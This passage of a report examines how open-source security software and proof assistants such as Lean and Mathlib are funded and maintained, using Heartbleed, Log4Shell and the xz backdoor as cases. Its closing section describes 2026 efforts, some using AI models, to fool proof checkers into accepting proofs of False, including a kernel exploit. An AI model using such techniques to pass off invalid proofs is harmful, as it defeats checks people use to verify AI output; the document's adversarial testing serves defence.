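| Tidelift | 19% |
| Other companies, directly | 5% |
| Individuals, directly | 5% |
| Open-source foundations | 3% |
| Governments and other public bodies | 1% |

About 30% of respondents to the Tidelift survey were the company's own paid partners, so it probably overstates how many maintainers are paid. It could also understate the number if people with a grievance are more willing to fill in a form about pay.

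Grams's *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* reports that 60% of maintainers in the same survey had quit a project or considered quitting, compared with 58% in 2023 and 59% in 2021. The rate has barely changed, so it is hard to call this a growing crisis, and the question groups people who only considered quitting with those who did. Half of the respondents disliked being paid too little or nothing, and 48% felt unappreciated. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* compares an earlier Tidelift survey with one of its own and finds that people consistently rank learning, creative work and making an impact above pay.

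Tidelift reports that paid maintainers are 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. But Tidelift pays maintainers to follow such practices, and many respondents were its partners, so the result partly reflects its own contracts. It also reports that 26% of paid maintainers work without a co-maintainer, compared with 61% of unpaid ones. Grams admits that cause and effect are unclear here. Money may attract helpers, or a popular project may attract both.

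The newest survey focuses on workload rather than income. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that close to a third of incoming changes were poor or AI-generated, and they now worry more about burning out than about code quality. The estimate combines poor changes with AI-generated ones that may be good. Still, large projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints of slow reviews, although they might have been expected to share the reviewing among more people.

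### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections between computers. In April 2014, when a large share of the web's secure servers relied on it, researchers at Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon disclosed a fault known as Heartbleed. To keep a connection open, one computer could send another a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

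A German doctoral student had written the code, and Stephen Henson, the only person who worked on OpenSSL full time, had reviewed and accepted it at the end of 2011. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled the project's money, wrote after the disclosure that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contracts for support or for features that a client wanted, though never as much as $1 million in a year. Marquess thought that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time people.

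In 2016 the writer Nadia Eghbal used OpenSSL as a central example in *Roads and Bridges*, a report for the Ford Foundation that did much to spread the idea that open source is neglected public infrastructure. Eghbal argued that most people wrongly assume somebody is already paying for open source, and that developers are uncomfortable talking about money.

A lack of money was probably part of the cause. The missing check is elementary, and a second reviewer with time to spare might well have caught it. But the person who knew the library best did review the code, and the project could have refused the feature, which few people needed, without spending anything. The OpenBSD programmers who started a rival version of the library blamed the original's general quality, particularly its custom memory manager, which bypassed protections against this kind of fault.

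Apple had a similar failure in the same year, though it was not short of money. In February 2014 it fixed a fault in which one accidentally duplicated line of code made iPhones and Macs skip part of the check that a secure website is genuine. Companies responded to Heartbleed by giving OpenSSL money for full-time staff, but in November 2022 the project disclosed two serious memory faults in a version released the year before.

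### Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events, such as a failed login. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported that certain text in a log entry would make Log4j fetch a program from another computer and run it. Since programs often log what users type, an attacker could sometimes take over a server by typing such text into a login form or a chat window.

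The Log4j library belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which accepts corporate sponsorship but doesn't pay people to write its projects' code. A few volunteers maintained the library. Ralph Goers, one of the main volunteers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors on GitHub.

The fault in Log4j came from a feature that was working more or less as designed. A contributor had offered it in 2013, and the volunteers accepted it. One of them, Volkan Yazıcı, said during the emergency that they all disliked the feature but had kept it to avoid breaking existing users' programs. Security researchers had described attacks on the underlying Java mechanism at a large conference in 2016, but apparently nobody connected them with Log4j, not even the many companies with big security teams that used it.

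In July 2022, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on the Log4j vulnerability. It concluded that volunteer projects like Log4j lack the resources to follow secure coding practices and have experts audit their work, and that a security review when the vulnerable feature was added might have caught the problem. One federal department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 17 years of full-time work, which is far more than a thorough review of the library would have taken.

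Lack of money was a cause of Log4Shell in the narrow sense that nobody had paid for security expertise on the project. General funding might have changed little, because a paid maintainer has the same reasons as a volunteer to keep an old feature that users depend on, and perhaps stronger ones if those users pay the salary.

### The xz backdoor

The xz case involved pressure on a maintainer rather than a mistake in the code. Lasse Collin had maintained xz, a set of compression tools found in nearly every Linux system, as an unpaid hobby and largely alone. In 2022, previously unknown accounts began complaining on the mailing list about slow progress and pressing for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems were limiting work on the project, and reminded them that it was unpaid.

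Somebody using the name Jia Tan was already helping. They had been sending useful changes since 2021 and had gradually gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release with a hidden backdoor. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and a script built it into the library. That script appeared only in the release package, not in the public repository. On some Linux systems the program that handles remote logins loads that library, so the attacker could run any command on those systems.

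Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while measuring the speed of a database. Freund investigated because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then, the backdoor had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated editions of Linux.

The xz attacker gave the project time, which its users had failed to do. A salary might have helped Collin ignore the pressure, but it would not have given him a trustworthy colleague, and a tired maintainer who is paid can still accept help from a capable volunteer. Well-funded companies have suffered the same kind of attack. In 2020, intruders put a backdoor into updates from SolarWinds, a listed American company that sells network management software, and around 18,000 customers installed them. As with xz, the malicious code entered during the build and did not appear in the source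 code that engineers normally read.

### How much money explains

People remember OpenSSL, Log4j and xz because they failed. Plenty of other software has one or two unpaid maintainers and has never caused a disaster, so finding thin staffing behind a disaster is weak evidence that it was the cause. If the Reddit count is roughly right and about half of core projects depend on one or two people, three failures would all come from such projects by chance about one time in nine. Only xz clearly fits that description, since OpenSSL and Log4j each had several developers, though hardly any were paid. The surveys don't include a proper test, which would count serious faults over many years in similar projects with and without funding.

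Funding for a large project can also fail to reach its components. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across large groups of machines, belongs to a foundation with hundreds of corporate members. In November 2025 its developers announced that they would retire Ingress NGINX, a widely used component that directs incoming web traffic. For years only one or two people had worked on it, in the evenings and at weekends.

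OpenSSL, Log4j and xz each lacked something money can buy: a second careful reader for OpenSSL, a security specialist for Log4j, and a vetted colleague for xz. But a donation with no plan for spending it might not have provided any of these. Blaming the failures on reliance on unpaid volunteers is therefore broadly right, though it overstates how much money alone would have helped.

### Faults now arrive faster than repairs

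In 2026 AI changed which part of open-source maintenance is scarce. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has stayed steady while the total has doubled, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled too.

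Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, discusses a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were recorded as fixed. Some of the rest will be recent, minor or already fixed without anybody updating the ledger. But if only half of them need work, maintainers still have more than 2,000 repairs to make in response to reports they did not ask for.

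Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits this imbalance well. A program can often confirm that a flaw is real, for instance by making the software crash, so a lab can set thousands of AI agents to look for flaws and count the results. But somebody who knows the project has to judge whether a repair fixes the flaw without breaking anything that users rely on. The volunteers who kept Log4j's dangerous feature made this kind of judgment and got it wrong.

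Checking reports before sending them helps. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. In 2025 the lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data, described the project as overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports. According to Zorz, the worthless reports had stopped by April 2026, and curl was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI. This is an improvement, but it gives maintainers more reports that they have to act on and can't simply discard.

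AI also speeds up repairs. In the Linux Foundation's survey of 234 people, those who use AI said it roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts reviewing time by more than 40%, with smaller savings on harder work. Whether the backlog grows depends on whether AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, and in 2026 finding was clearly ahead. Projects are also receiving more code. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) draws on another Linux Foundation study, which found that AI coding tools add to the work of updating components and to security debt, meaning known weaknesses that nobody has dealt with yet. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) relays a warning from computer scientists that many of the projects facing this extra reviewing have no reliable money for upkeep.

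### Whether verification software is similar

Proof assistants most resemble other open-source projects in how few people maintain them. A few dozen people maintain Mathlib, and far fewer maintain a kernel. Many proofs, and the claims that rest on them, depend on what those people accept. A fault in a kernel can also go unnoticed for a long time, as Heartbleed did, because every valid proof still works. Proof assistants, like curl, also receive a flood of AI-written reports and contributions.

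Proof assistants have far fewer users than OpenSSL or Log4j, so a lucky discovery like Freund's is less likely. But, as Olson argued, small groups find it easier to fund shared work. The three failures involved software with so many corporate users that no single company felt responsible for it. If Amazon or an AI lab is one of a few heavy users of a proof checker, it can hardly assume that somebody else is looking after it.

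Another difference is that many maintainers of formal libraries are salaried academics, though their universities may not regard maintenance as part of the job. In Tidelift's survey, such a person could truthfully answer "unpaid hobbyist". Their position is more secure than Collin's was, and a shortage is more likely to appear as slow reviews, or as a maintainer who leaves when a fellowship ends. It would also be hard to see in a spending survey. One respondent to Boysel and colleagues, from a large research university, had no idea how the university contributed to open source, because programmers were working in so many parts of it.

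The most important difference is that people can recheck a proof. After Heartbleed, nobody could tell which servers had leaked their keys, so careful operators replaced them all. When developers fix a soundness bug, they can run every stored proof through the corrected kernel, and the proofs that relied on the bug will fail. An independent checker can catch those proofs before anyone knows the bug exists. Rechecking large proofs takes a lot of computing, as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, and it comes too late if someone has already relied on a false claim. It also won't catch an incorrect specification.

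Rechecking also gives some protection against an attack like the one on xz. The kernel checks any proof a stranger sends to Mathlib, so the maintainers don't have to trust the sender. They still have to trust, or carefully read, changes to definitions, build scripts and the kernel itself, because a kernel can't replace that review. An attacker as patient as Jia Tan would presumably target one of those, so reviewers' time is most valuable there.

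Evaluation harnesses get much less of this protection, which makes them closer to OpenSSL than to proof checkers in this respect. Evaluators can rescore saved records of the attempts if a scorer was faulty. But if a tool inside the sandbox was broken, the model never had a fair attempt, and evaluators can only fix the result by repeating the test. That takes computing time and may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

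## Who funds proof assistants and their libraries

Donors usually announce large gifts to open-source projects, and the recipients publish plans. These records cover Lean well and other proof assistants much less well, but they are vague about what the money buys. "Support for Lean" can mean a new editor, a research project or a reviewer's salary, and only the salary pays for maintenance.

### From Microsoft to a temporary non-profit

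Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research supported Lean for most of its first decade, mainly by paying his salary. Mathlib began separately in 2017 as a volunteer project. According to Lean FRO's *About*, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) in July 2023 to take over Lean's development. A focused research organisation is a non-profit run like a start-up, with a paid team, one technical goal and a limited life. Lean FRO is part of Convergent Research, which sets up such organisations in many fields.

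Lean FRO had 20 members by January 2026, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026). De Moura is Lean FRO's chief architect but works for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. His work for Lean FRO is *in-kind support*, meaning help given as staff time, computing or access to AI models instead of cash.

Lean FRO's philanthropic backers include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation, Simons Foundation International and Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains why formal proof appeals to a funder of mathematics. Mathematicians can't check every result they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. Formal proofs let them also build on work by people they don't know.

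Lean FRO does not say how much each backer gave. Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million since 2021, but that covers all its organisations.

### The gifts on record

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Date | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early backers | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | From 2023 | Not stated | General development |
| XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund | $18 million | 2024–25 | Varies by grant | Research, new tools, datasets |
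| Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million | July 2025 | Three years | New user interface |
| Alex Gerko | Mathlib Initiative | $5 million | July 2025 | Not stated | Reviewing, shared tools, documentation |
| Harmonic | Lean FRO | $300,000 | February 2026 | Not stated | General development |
| XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund | $13.5 million | March 2026 | 12–24 months for most grants | Research, new tools, datasets |
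| Amazon | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | July 2026 | "Long-term" | General development |
| XTX Markets | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Simons Foundation | Mathematicians | $15 million, partly in kind | October 2026 | Not stated | Workshops and assessment of AI results |

Gerko gave $10 million, or 97%, of the $10.3 million in disclosed gifts to Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. This percentage overstates Lean's dependence on him because the amounts from several other donors are missing. Gerko's company also supplied the AI for Math Fund's $31.5 million, about three times the disclosed gifts to the software itself.

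Half of Gerko's 2025 gift is *earmarked funding*, which the recipient may spend only on a purpose the donor names. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* says this half will make Lean easier to use, with more natural language and a better link between formal and informal mathematics. It doesn't pay for work on the kernel, but it could free up money for that work if Lean FRO would otherwise have paid for the usability improvements from its general budget.

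Harmonic, a start-up whose AI model Aristotle uses Lean to check its answers, donated $300,000 to the Lean FRO. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls the gift the beginning of a partnership, so more donations may follow.

Amazon's gift is probably the most important. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes Amazon executives Byron Cook and Shawn Bice, who promise "substantial, long-term financial support" and call the gift the largest single donation in Lean FRO's history. They give no figure, but it must exceed $5 million to be larger than Gerko's.

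Cook and Bice also explain why Amazon wants Lean developed outside the company. Customers, auditors and regulators can inspect a tool that a community governs, so they have more reason to trust proofs made with it. Outside contributors also produce libraries that Amazon can use. Both reasons fit the idea of complementary products, since Amazon sells services that rely on Lean, including one that keeps AI agents within a customer's rules. Amazon would lose some of that trust if people came to see Lean as the company's own tool. Lean FRO has good reason to look for other donors, since its largest donor already employs its chief architect.

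About two months after Amazon's announcement, XTX Markets promised Lean FRO additional support. A donor paying only because nobody else would might have cut back instead. But neither sum is public, so XTX may still have given less than it would have without Amazon's contribution.

### What a year of Lean costs

In another talk with the same title, de Moura gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Gerko's $5 million pays for a three-year project with five engineers. If the whole sum goes on those five people, including their equipment and overheads, and the rest of the staff cost the same, then

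```
$5 million ÷ (5 people × 3 years) ≈ $333,000 per person per year
20 people × $333,000              ≈ $6.7 million per year
```

This figure is probably high, because some of the $5 million may pay for computing or outside work, and Amazon pays de Moura. At $200,000 a person, the total would be $4 million. A range of $4 million to $7 million a year seems reasonable for all of Lean FRO, not counting Mathlib.

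On the higher estimate, the $5.3 million in disclosed gifts to Lean FRO would cover less than ten months at its current size. It has existed for more than three years, so most of its money must have come from gifts of undisclosed size. Harmonic's $300,000 would cover about 16 days. But Lean FRO is cheap compared with the companies that build on it. The start-up Pramaana Labs announced $27 million of investment in June 2026 for verification based on Lean, enough to run Lean FRO for four years.

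Only part of this spending is upkeep. Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a good deal of maintenance: fixing long-standing problems in the standard library, testing whether changes to Lean break other people's projects, and strengthening the kernel after a soundness bug. Lean FRO also plans to add commands that let ordinary users recheck a project with several kernels, which would directly help assurance claims. Much of the rest is new development, such as an automatic code formatter, a way to call Lean from Python, a tool for AI agents and a library of verified algebra programs.

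The plan does not give staff numbers for each item. If upkeep takes a third to a half of all staff time, it costs between $1.3 million and $3.4 million a year. That is a small sum for Amazon or an AI lab, but more than most university departments could spend on one piece of software.

New features can also create work for people outside Lean FRO, because Mathlib and every other project have to adapt when the team redesigns part of the language. De Moura defends these changes by arguing that some design mistakes become visible only in a library as large as Mathlib, and that fixing them early takes less work. He also promises that 2026 will be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library. If Lean FRO keeps this promise, it will help unpaid maintainers more than a modest donation could.

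Lean FRO has also done some of this work itself. For its second year, it planned to assign employees to the priorities of Mathlib's maintainers and to reduce the library's technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) so that Mathlib could grow to ten million lines. It again listed help with that debt among its main objectives for the third year. Donors who fund Lean therefore also pay for part of Mathlib's upkeep.

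### The deadline in August 2028

Lean FRO must be self-sustaining by August 2028, five years after it began, and then become the Lean Foundation. De Moura does not define "self-sustaining" in his slides. In practice, the foundation will need income that doesn't depend on the original gifts.

If Lean FRO spends $6.7 million a year, it would need about $11 million to operate from December 2026 to the deadline, and $6.7 million a year after that. Twenty companies could cover the annual cost if each paid for one engineer, as could about 22 gifts a year the size of Harmonic's. To cover it from investments alone, spending 4% of them a year, the foundation would need about $170 million.

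The organization could also scale back once Lean's standard library is finished and the language is stable, leaving a smaller team to maintain them. If maintenance alone costs at most $3.4 million a year, a foundation with half the present income could keep Lean working, though it would add little. Its donors might find that hard to accept, since several give because they want something new.

Amazon's long-term support makes it unlikely that Lean will run out of money in 2028. The greater risk is that the foundation will depend on one company. Lean FRO already refers to "customers" in its plans, and says they have asked for Lean to include the tools that AI agents use. An organisation that needs regular income will naturally listen to such requests. Lean FRO has also declined, for now, to build the debugger that users keep asking for, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs and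 its compiler engineers have little time.

### Who reviews changes to Mathlib

Mathlib had 1.56 million lines in June 2024 and had grown by 60% by October 2026. Slides by Baanen or a colleague list 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom are maintainers who can accept a change. The Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers* describes reviewers as experienced contributors who comment on a change and, once satisfied, queue it for a maintainer's final decision.

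The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* calls this queue the main limit on the library's growth. In autumn 2025, about 300 changes were waiting for a response, typically for around two weeks. About 1,500 changes were open in total, presumably because many were waiting for their authors to revise them or for other work to finish.

These two figures give a rough estimate of the workload. In a steady queue, the number of items waiting equals the number arriving each week times the average wait in weeks. If 300 changes wait two weeks on average, about 150 review requests arrive each week, or nearly three per reviewer. The true number may be lower, because the two weeks is a median and a few very long waits would raise the average. Still, some reviews involve reading hundreds of lines of unfamiliar mathematics, and most reviewers have other jobs.

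Gerko's second $5 million is the clearest case of a large gift that pays for this kind of upkeep. The original announcement described it as money to expand the mathematics in the library and add functions, including definitions useful for programming, rather than as money for upkeep. The Mathlib Initiative then made faster reviewing its first objective. It planned to hire research mathematicians as professional editors, who would sort new changes, do a first review and send each one to a suitable expert. It aimed to have contributors get a response within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. It also planned to organise the documentation and coordinate versions, so that one project could use several libraries that each depend on Mathlib.

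The Mathlib Initiative is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that manages donors' projects, as Oliver Nash explains in a discussion among users (Nash, Tooby-Smith and Rothgang, 2025, *Zulip Chat Archive*). It could stay there or become independent. Nash describes it as a group of people whose job is to support the maintainers. Volunteers therefore still control what enters the library, while donors pay for part of the work. This is probably the best arrangement available to donors who want to fund upkeep without having a say in the mathematics.

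At about $333,000 per person per year, $5 million would pay for five editors for three years. Academic salaries are lower, so the money may well go further. But thequantummilkman points out in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that AI tools are adding to the number of open changes while reviewers' time stays limited. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed sending AI-written contributions to a separate library. In July 2026, Lean FRO launched a similar project, Tau Ceti, in which mathematicians choose the goals, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each change against published criteria. This should spare Mathlib's reviewers some of the AI-written contributions, though anyone who relies on Tau Ceti's definitions will want to know how well an AI reviewer can judge them.

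### Research grants for AI and mathematics

XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9 million, which it doubled after receiving 280 applications, according to the University of Cambridge. The fund chose 29 projects, so the average grant was around $620,000. By de Moura's count, 14 of them involve Lean.

Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) announced a further $13.5 million, with $10.5 million for a new round of grants and $3 million for smaller grants and other activities. Each grant in the new round provides $100,000 to $1 million over 12 to 24 months. The fund supports work that is unlikely to happen otherwise and could advance the whole field. The announcement's dateline appears to be a year too early.

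These conditions suit new work better than upkeep. *Announcement AI for Math Fund* lists four categories: software tools, datasets, community resources such as textbooks, and high-risk ideas. The first category includes "production grade" tools, and the later round accepts proposals for upgrades, so a maintainer could apply for money to improve an existing program. But upkeep doesn't end after 24 months, and it is hard to present as a breakthrough.

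Two of the winning projects seem useful but will need work after their grants end. MIT News' *AI for Math grants accelerate mathematical discovery* describes a project to connect Mathlib to the LMFDB, a large database of objects from number theory, so that proof assistants could look up results there and pick out which ones to prove formally. Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* describes a two-year project at Imperial College London to translate statements from recent journal articles into formal language. Somebody must update the connection when Mathlib or the database changes, and the formal statements may stop compiling as Lean develops. Each successful grant therefore creates more software to maintain, usually without funding the maintenance.

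### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give

On 14 October 2026, the list of sponsors on Lean's website did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. None of them appears to have announced a direct gift to Lean FRO since then. All three have used Lean for prominent results in mathematics, and in an endorsement on the same page, Google DeepMind says that Lean was key to building its AlphaProof system.

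A sponsor list can miss a good deal of support, such as anonymous gifts and the time of a lab's employees. Google DeepMind supports CSLib, a newer Lean library for computer science, together with Amazon, the University of Southern Denmark and a centre at Stanford. The Lean@Google hackathon in December 2025 also led Lean FRO to start work on a new framework for verifying software. Google DeepMind therefore gives something back, but CSLib serves software verification, which the company has its own reasons to want, and supporting it doesn't pay anyone to maintain Lean's kernel.

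The day after that copy of the sponsor list, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI, in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million and that both companies will also give funded researchers access to AI tools and computing. It says the announcements gave no separate amounts for Anthropic or the foundation. A later Chinese report, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), puts Anthropic's part at $5 million in money, computing and access to Claude. That would leave $5 million for the foundation.

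The cash value of the effort is uncertain because a company may value access to its own model at the price customers pay, even though providing it costs much less. A researcher who wants to test a proof with Claude would benefit either way, but a software project cannot pay its staff with access to Claude.

The Simons Foundation will fund selected proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities in which mathematicians assess AI results and develop standards for reviewing them. None of the money is set aside for maintaining Lean, Mathlib or any other tool. Some of it could still go to maintenance, because "other activities" might be broad enough for a maintainer to apply and the foundation has paid for Lean's development before.

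The effort was partly a response to complaints. On 6 October, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, and only about 42% of the main results came with any Lean code. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody in the field had asked for the work, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). Paying people to read the manuscripts is a reasonable answer to that complaint. It also funds judgment that no program can supply and that the multitask model suggests a lab would neglect. The software that checks the other proofs is a separate expense, and the $15 million would have covered Lean FRO for at least two years.

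### Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light

Lean's rivals depend much more on salaries. Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, began the program now called Rocq in 1984. Inria still employs several of Rocq's main developers, and French universities and other institutions employ more. Because a public employer can support software for decades without announcing a gift, Rocq's funding is harder to measure than Lean's. It may be more secure, since a permanent researcher's salary does not end in 2028. But research institutes promote people mainly for research, and a developer who spends a year making releases may have little to publish.

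Isabelle is also a university project. Lawrence Paulson started it in Cambridge's computer science department in 1986, and Tobias Nipkow's group at the Technical University of Munich became its second centre of development. The Cambridge department has one of the 29 AI for Math grants. As with the Lean projects, such a grant pays for a defined piece of research, not for the years of releases that follow.

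HOL Light is smaller still. John Harrison wrote most of it and has worked on it for about 30 years, first as an academic and then at Intel and Amazon, which uses it to verify cryptographic code. Its kernel is only a few hundred lines long, which keeps maintenance costs low. A company that relies on HOL Light can maintain it cheaply by employing Harrison, who knows it best, but would lose his expertise if he retired or changed jobs.

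Applying Lean's $4 million to $7 million to any of these programs would be misleading, because Lean FRO is building a programming language, a web interface and tools for AI agents as well as a proof assistant. At Lean FRO's cost per person, three or four engineers could probably keep an established system working for around $1 million a year if it changed slowly, but its users would get fewer new features.

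### The solvers Z3 and cvc5

Many verification tools also use a *solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true. For example, an engineer can use a solver to check whether any input would make a program divide by zero. If the solver correctly finds no such input, the program will never divide by zero.

Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner wrote Z3, the best-known SMT solver, at Microsoft Research. Microsoft made it free for commercial use in 2015 and has funded it mainly through the salaries of Bjørner and a few colleagues, as it once did for Lean. Bjørner kept working on Z3 after de Moura turned to Lean, and Microsoft has been able to provide this continuity because it uses Z3 itself.

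cvc5 comes from universities, chiefly Stanford and Iowa, with help from Amazon. NWQuantum's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* traces the connection to 2018, when Cook told a conference in Oxford that his team at Amazon was using an earlier version to find logic problems in code. A meeting with the Stanford researchers followed and led to cvc5, which now handles about a billion checks a day at Amazon. If upkeep cost $1 million a year, each of those checks would cost about three ten-thousandths of a cent. Amazon would have a good reason to pay the whole bill, as Olson's theory of a privileged group predicts.

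Companies can also fund solvers through research grants. SAtRes' *Amazon Research Award for Resource-Efficient SAT in HPC & Clouds* (2026) reports a gift of $80,000 in cash and $40,000 in cloud credits to Dominik Schreiber in Karlsruhe, Germany. The gift will support research on making large solvers start faster and use fewer machines. The cash would pay for about three months of one engineer's work at Lean FRO's estimated rate.

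Amazon is now involved in almost every part of this field. It employs Lean's chief architect and HOL Light's author, and it is Lean FRO's largest donor. Clark Barrett, one of the leaders of cvc5, divides his time between Stanford and Amazon. A change of strategy at Amazon could therefore weaken several tools at once, even though they look independent and have different users.

### Public programmes

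Governments spend a lot on formal methods, mostly on research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed to develop the world models, specifications and verifiers described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA runs Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), which aims to build an AI co-author for pure mathematics. Both programmes may produce software that others come to rely on, but neither exists to maintain the proof assistants its researchers use. Research teams that find a bug in a proof assistant will often fix it, however.

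The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has provided longer-lasting support through the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2025 (Roberts 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). The next month, the institute helped run a week-long workshop in which mathematicians formalized material on partial differential equations in Lean. Such workshops train people who may later become maintainers, but in the short run they also give Mathlib's reviewers more new material to check.

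The NSF also has a programme for open-source software, Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems. It helps a project set up the organisation it needs to survive, such as a governing board and a fundraising plan, but does not pay for software development. Such a grant might help Lean FRO prepare for 2028, but it would not pay for reviewers.

Researchers can sometimes pay for maintenance with grants meant for other work. A team funded to verify a compiler may spend a month repairing the library it depends on, and may mention only the compiler in its report to the funder. Public money probably supports more maintenance than one would guess from the names of the programmes, but only irregularly and only until the project ends.

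### Salaries and volunteers

Universities pay for some of Mathlib's upkeep, perhaps without knowing it, and no list of gifts includes this support. *Growing Mathlib*, by Baanen and colleagues, is a good example. Of its six authors, two give Lean FRO as an employer, one of them together with Utrecht University. Three others work only for universities, in South Carolina, Bonn and Warwick, and one gives no employer.

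If each of the 53 reviewers spends four hours a week on Mathlib for 48 weeks a year, together they give about 10,000 hours, the equivalent of between five and six full-time jobs. That work would be worth nearly $600,000 a year at $100,000 a job, or about $1.9 million at Lean FRO's estimated cost per person. The four hours are a guess, and Lean FRO or the Mathlib Initiative already pays some of the reviewers. But even the lower figure is about twice what Harmonic gave, and it recurs every year.

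Lean FRO recruits many of its staff from Lean's own community, so money for a new position often goes to someone who was already contributing. If a volunteer who would have kept reviewing for four hours a week is hired for 40, the funding adds at most 36 hours of work a week. The gain is smaller if other volunteers decide that reviewing is now the staff's job. It is larger if the new employee would otherwise have had to give up Mathlib for another job, as people on short university contracts often do.

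## What the 2026 bug hunts in proof checkers showed

In 2026 several people directly tested whether proof checkers could be fooled, which a project's budget does not show. They mostly did this by setting AI models to find proofs of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof and from which anything follows. Such a search is an adversarial test, because it looks for the worst input instead of a typical one. If the checker accepts a proof of `False`, it definitely has a bug, but a failed search shows only that one searcher did not find such a proof with a certain amount of effort.

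### The first attacks

In January 2026 James Hanson disguised a negative number as one of Lean's natural numbers, which can't be negative. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) showed that the kernel's fast arithmetic then treated the number as neither above a certain huge value nor at or below it. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof. Comparator rejected it because it writes a proof out as text and reads it back, which turned the disguised number into an ordinary one and broke the proof. A SafeVerify developer who uses the name GasStationManager released a fix within six hours.

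Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, replied in the same discussion that everyday Lean is fast because it assumes an honest user, and that separate checkers exist for dishonest ones. Another participant, Vlad Tsyrklevich, asked who besides AI companies had any reason to care about a rigged proof. Böving mentioned automated competitions, and added that having a judge that can't be fooled is partly marketing. If AI companies gain the most from a checker that withstands attack, Olson's theory suggests that they are the most likely to pay for one.

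In March Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search both Rocq and Lean. The model found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, though it did break some of Lean's independent checkers. Stérin cautioned that these results don't rank the two systems, because experts had given the model better hints about Rocq. The French public institutions that employ Rocq's developers bear most of the cost of repairing it. Four months later, a proof of `False` was found in Lean's official kernel as well.

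### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it and reported no unusual axioms. So did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the fault. De Moura wrote a repair within an hour, according to his *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), and Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO reviewed it.

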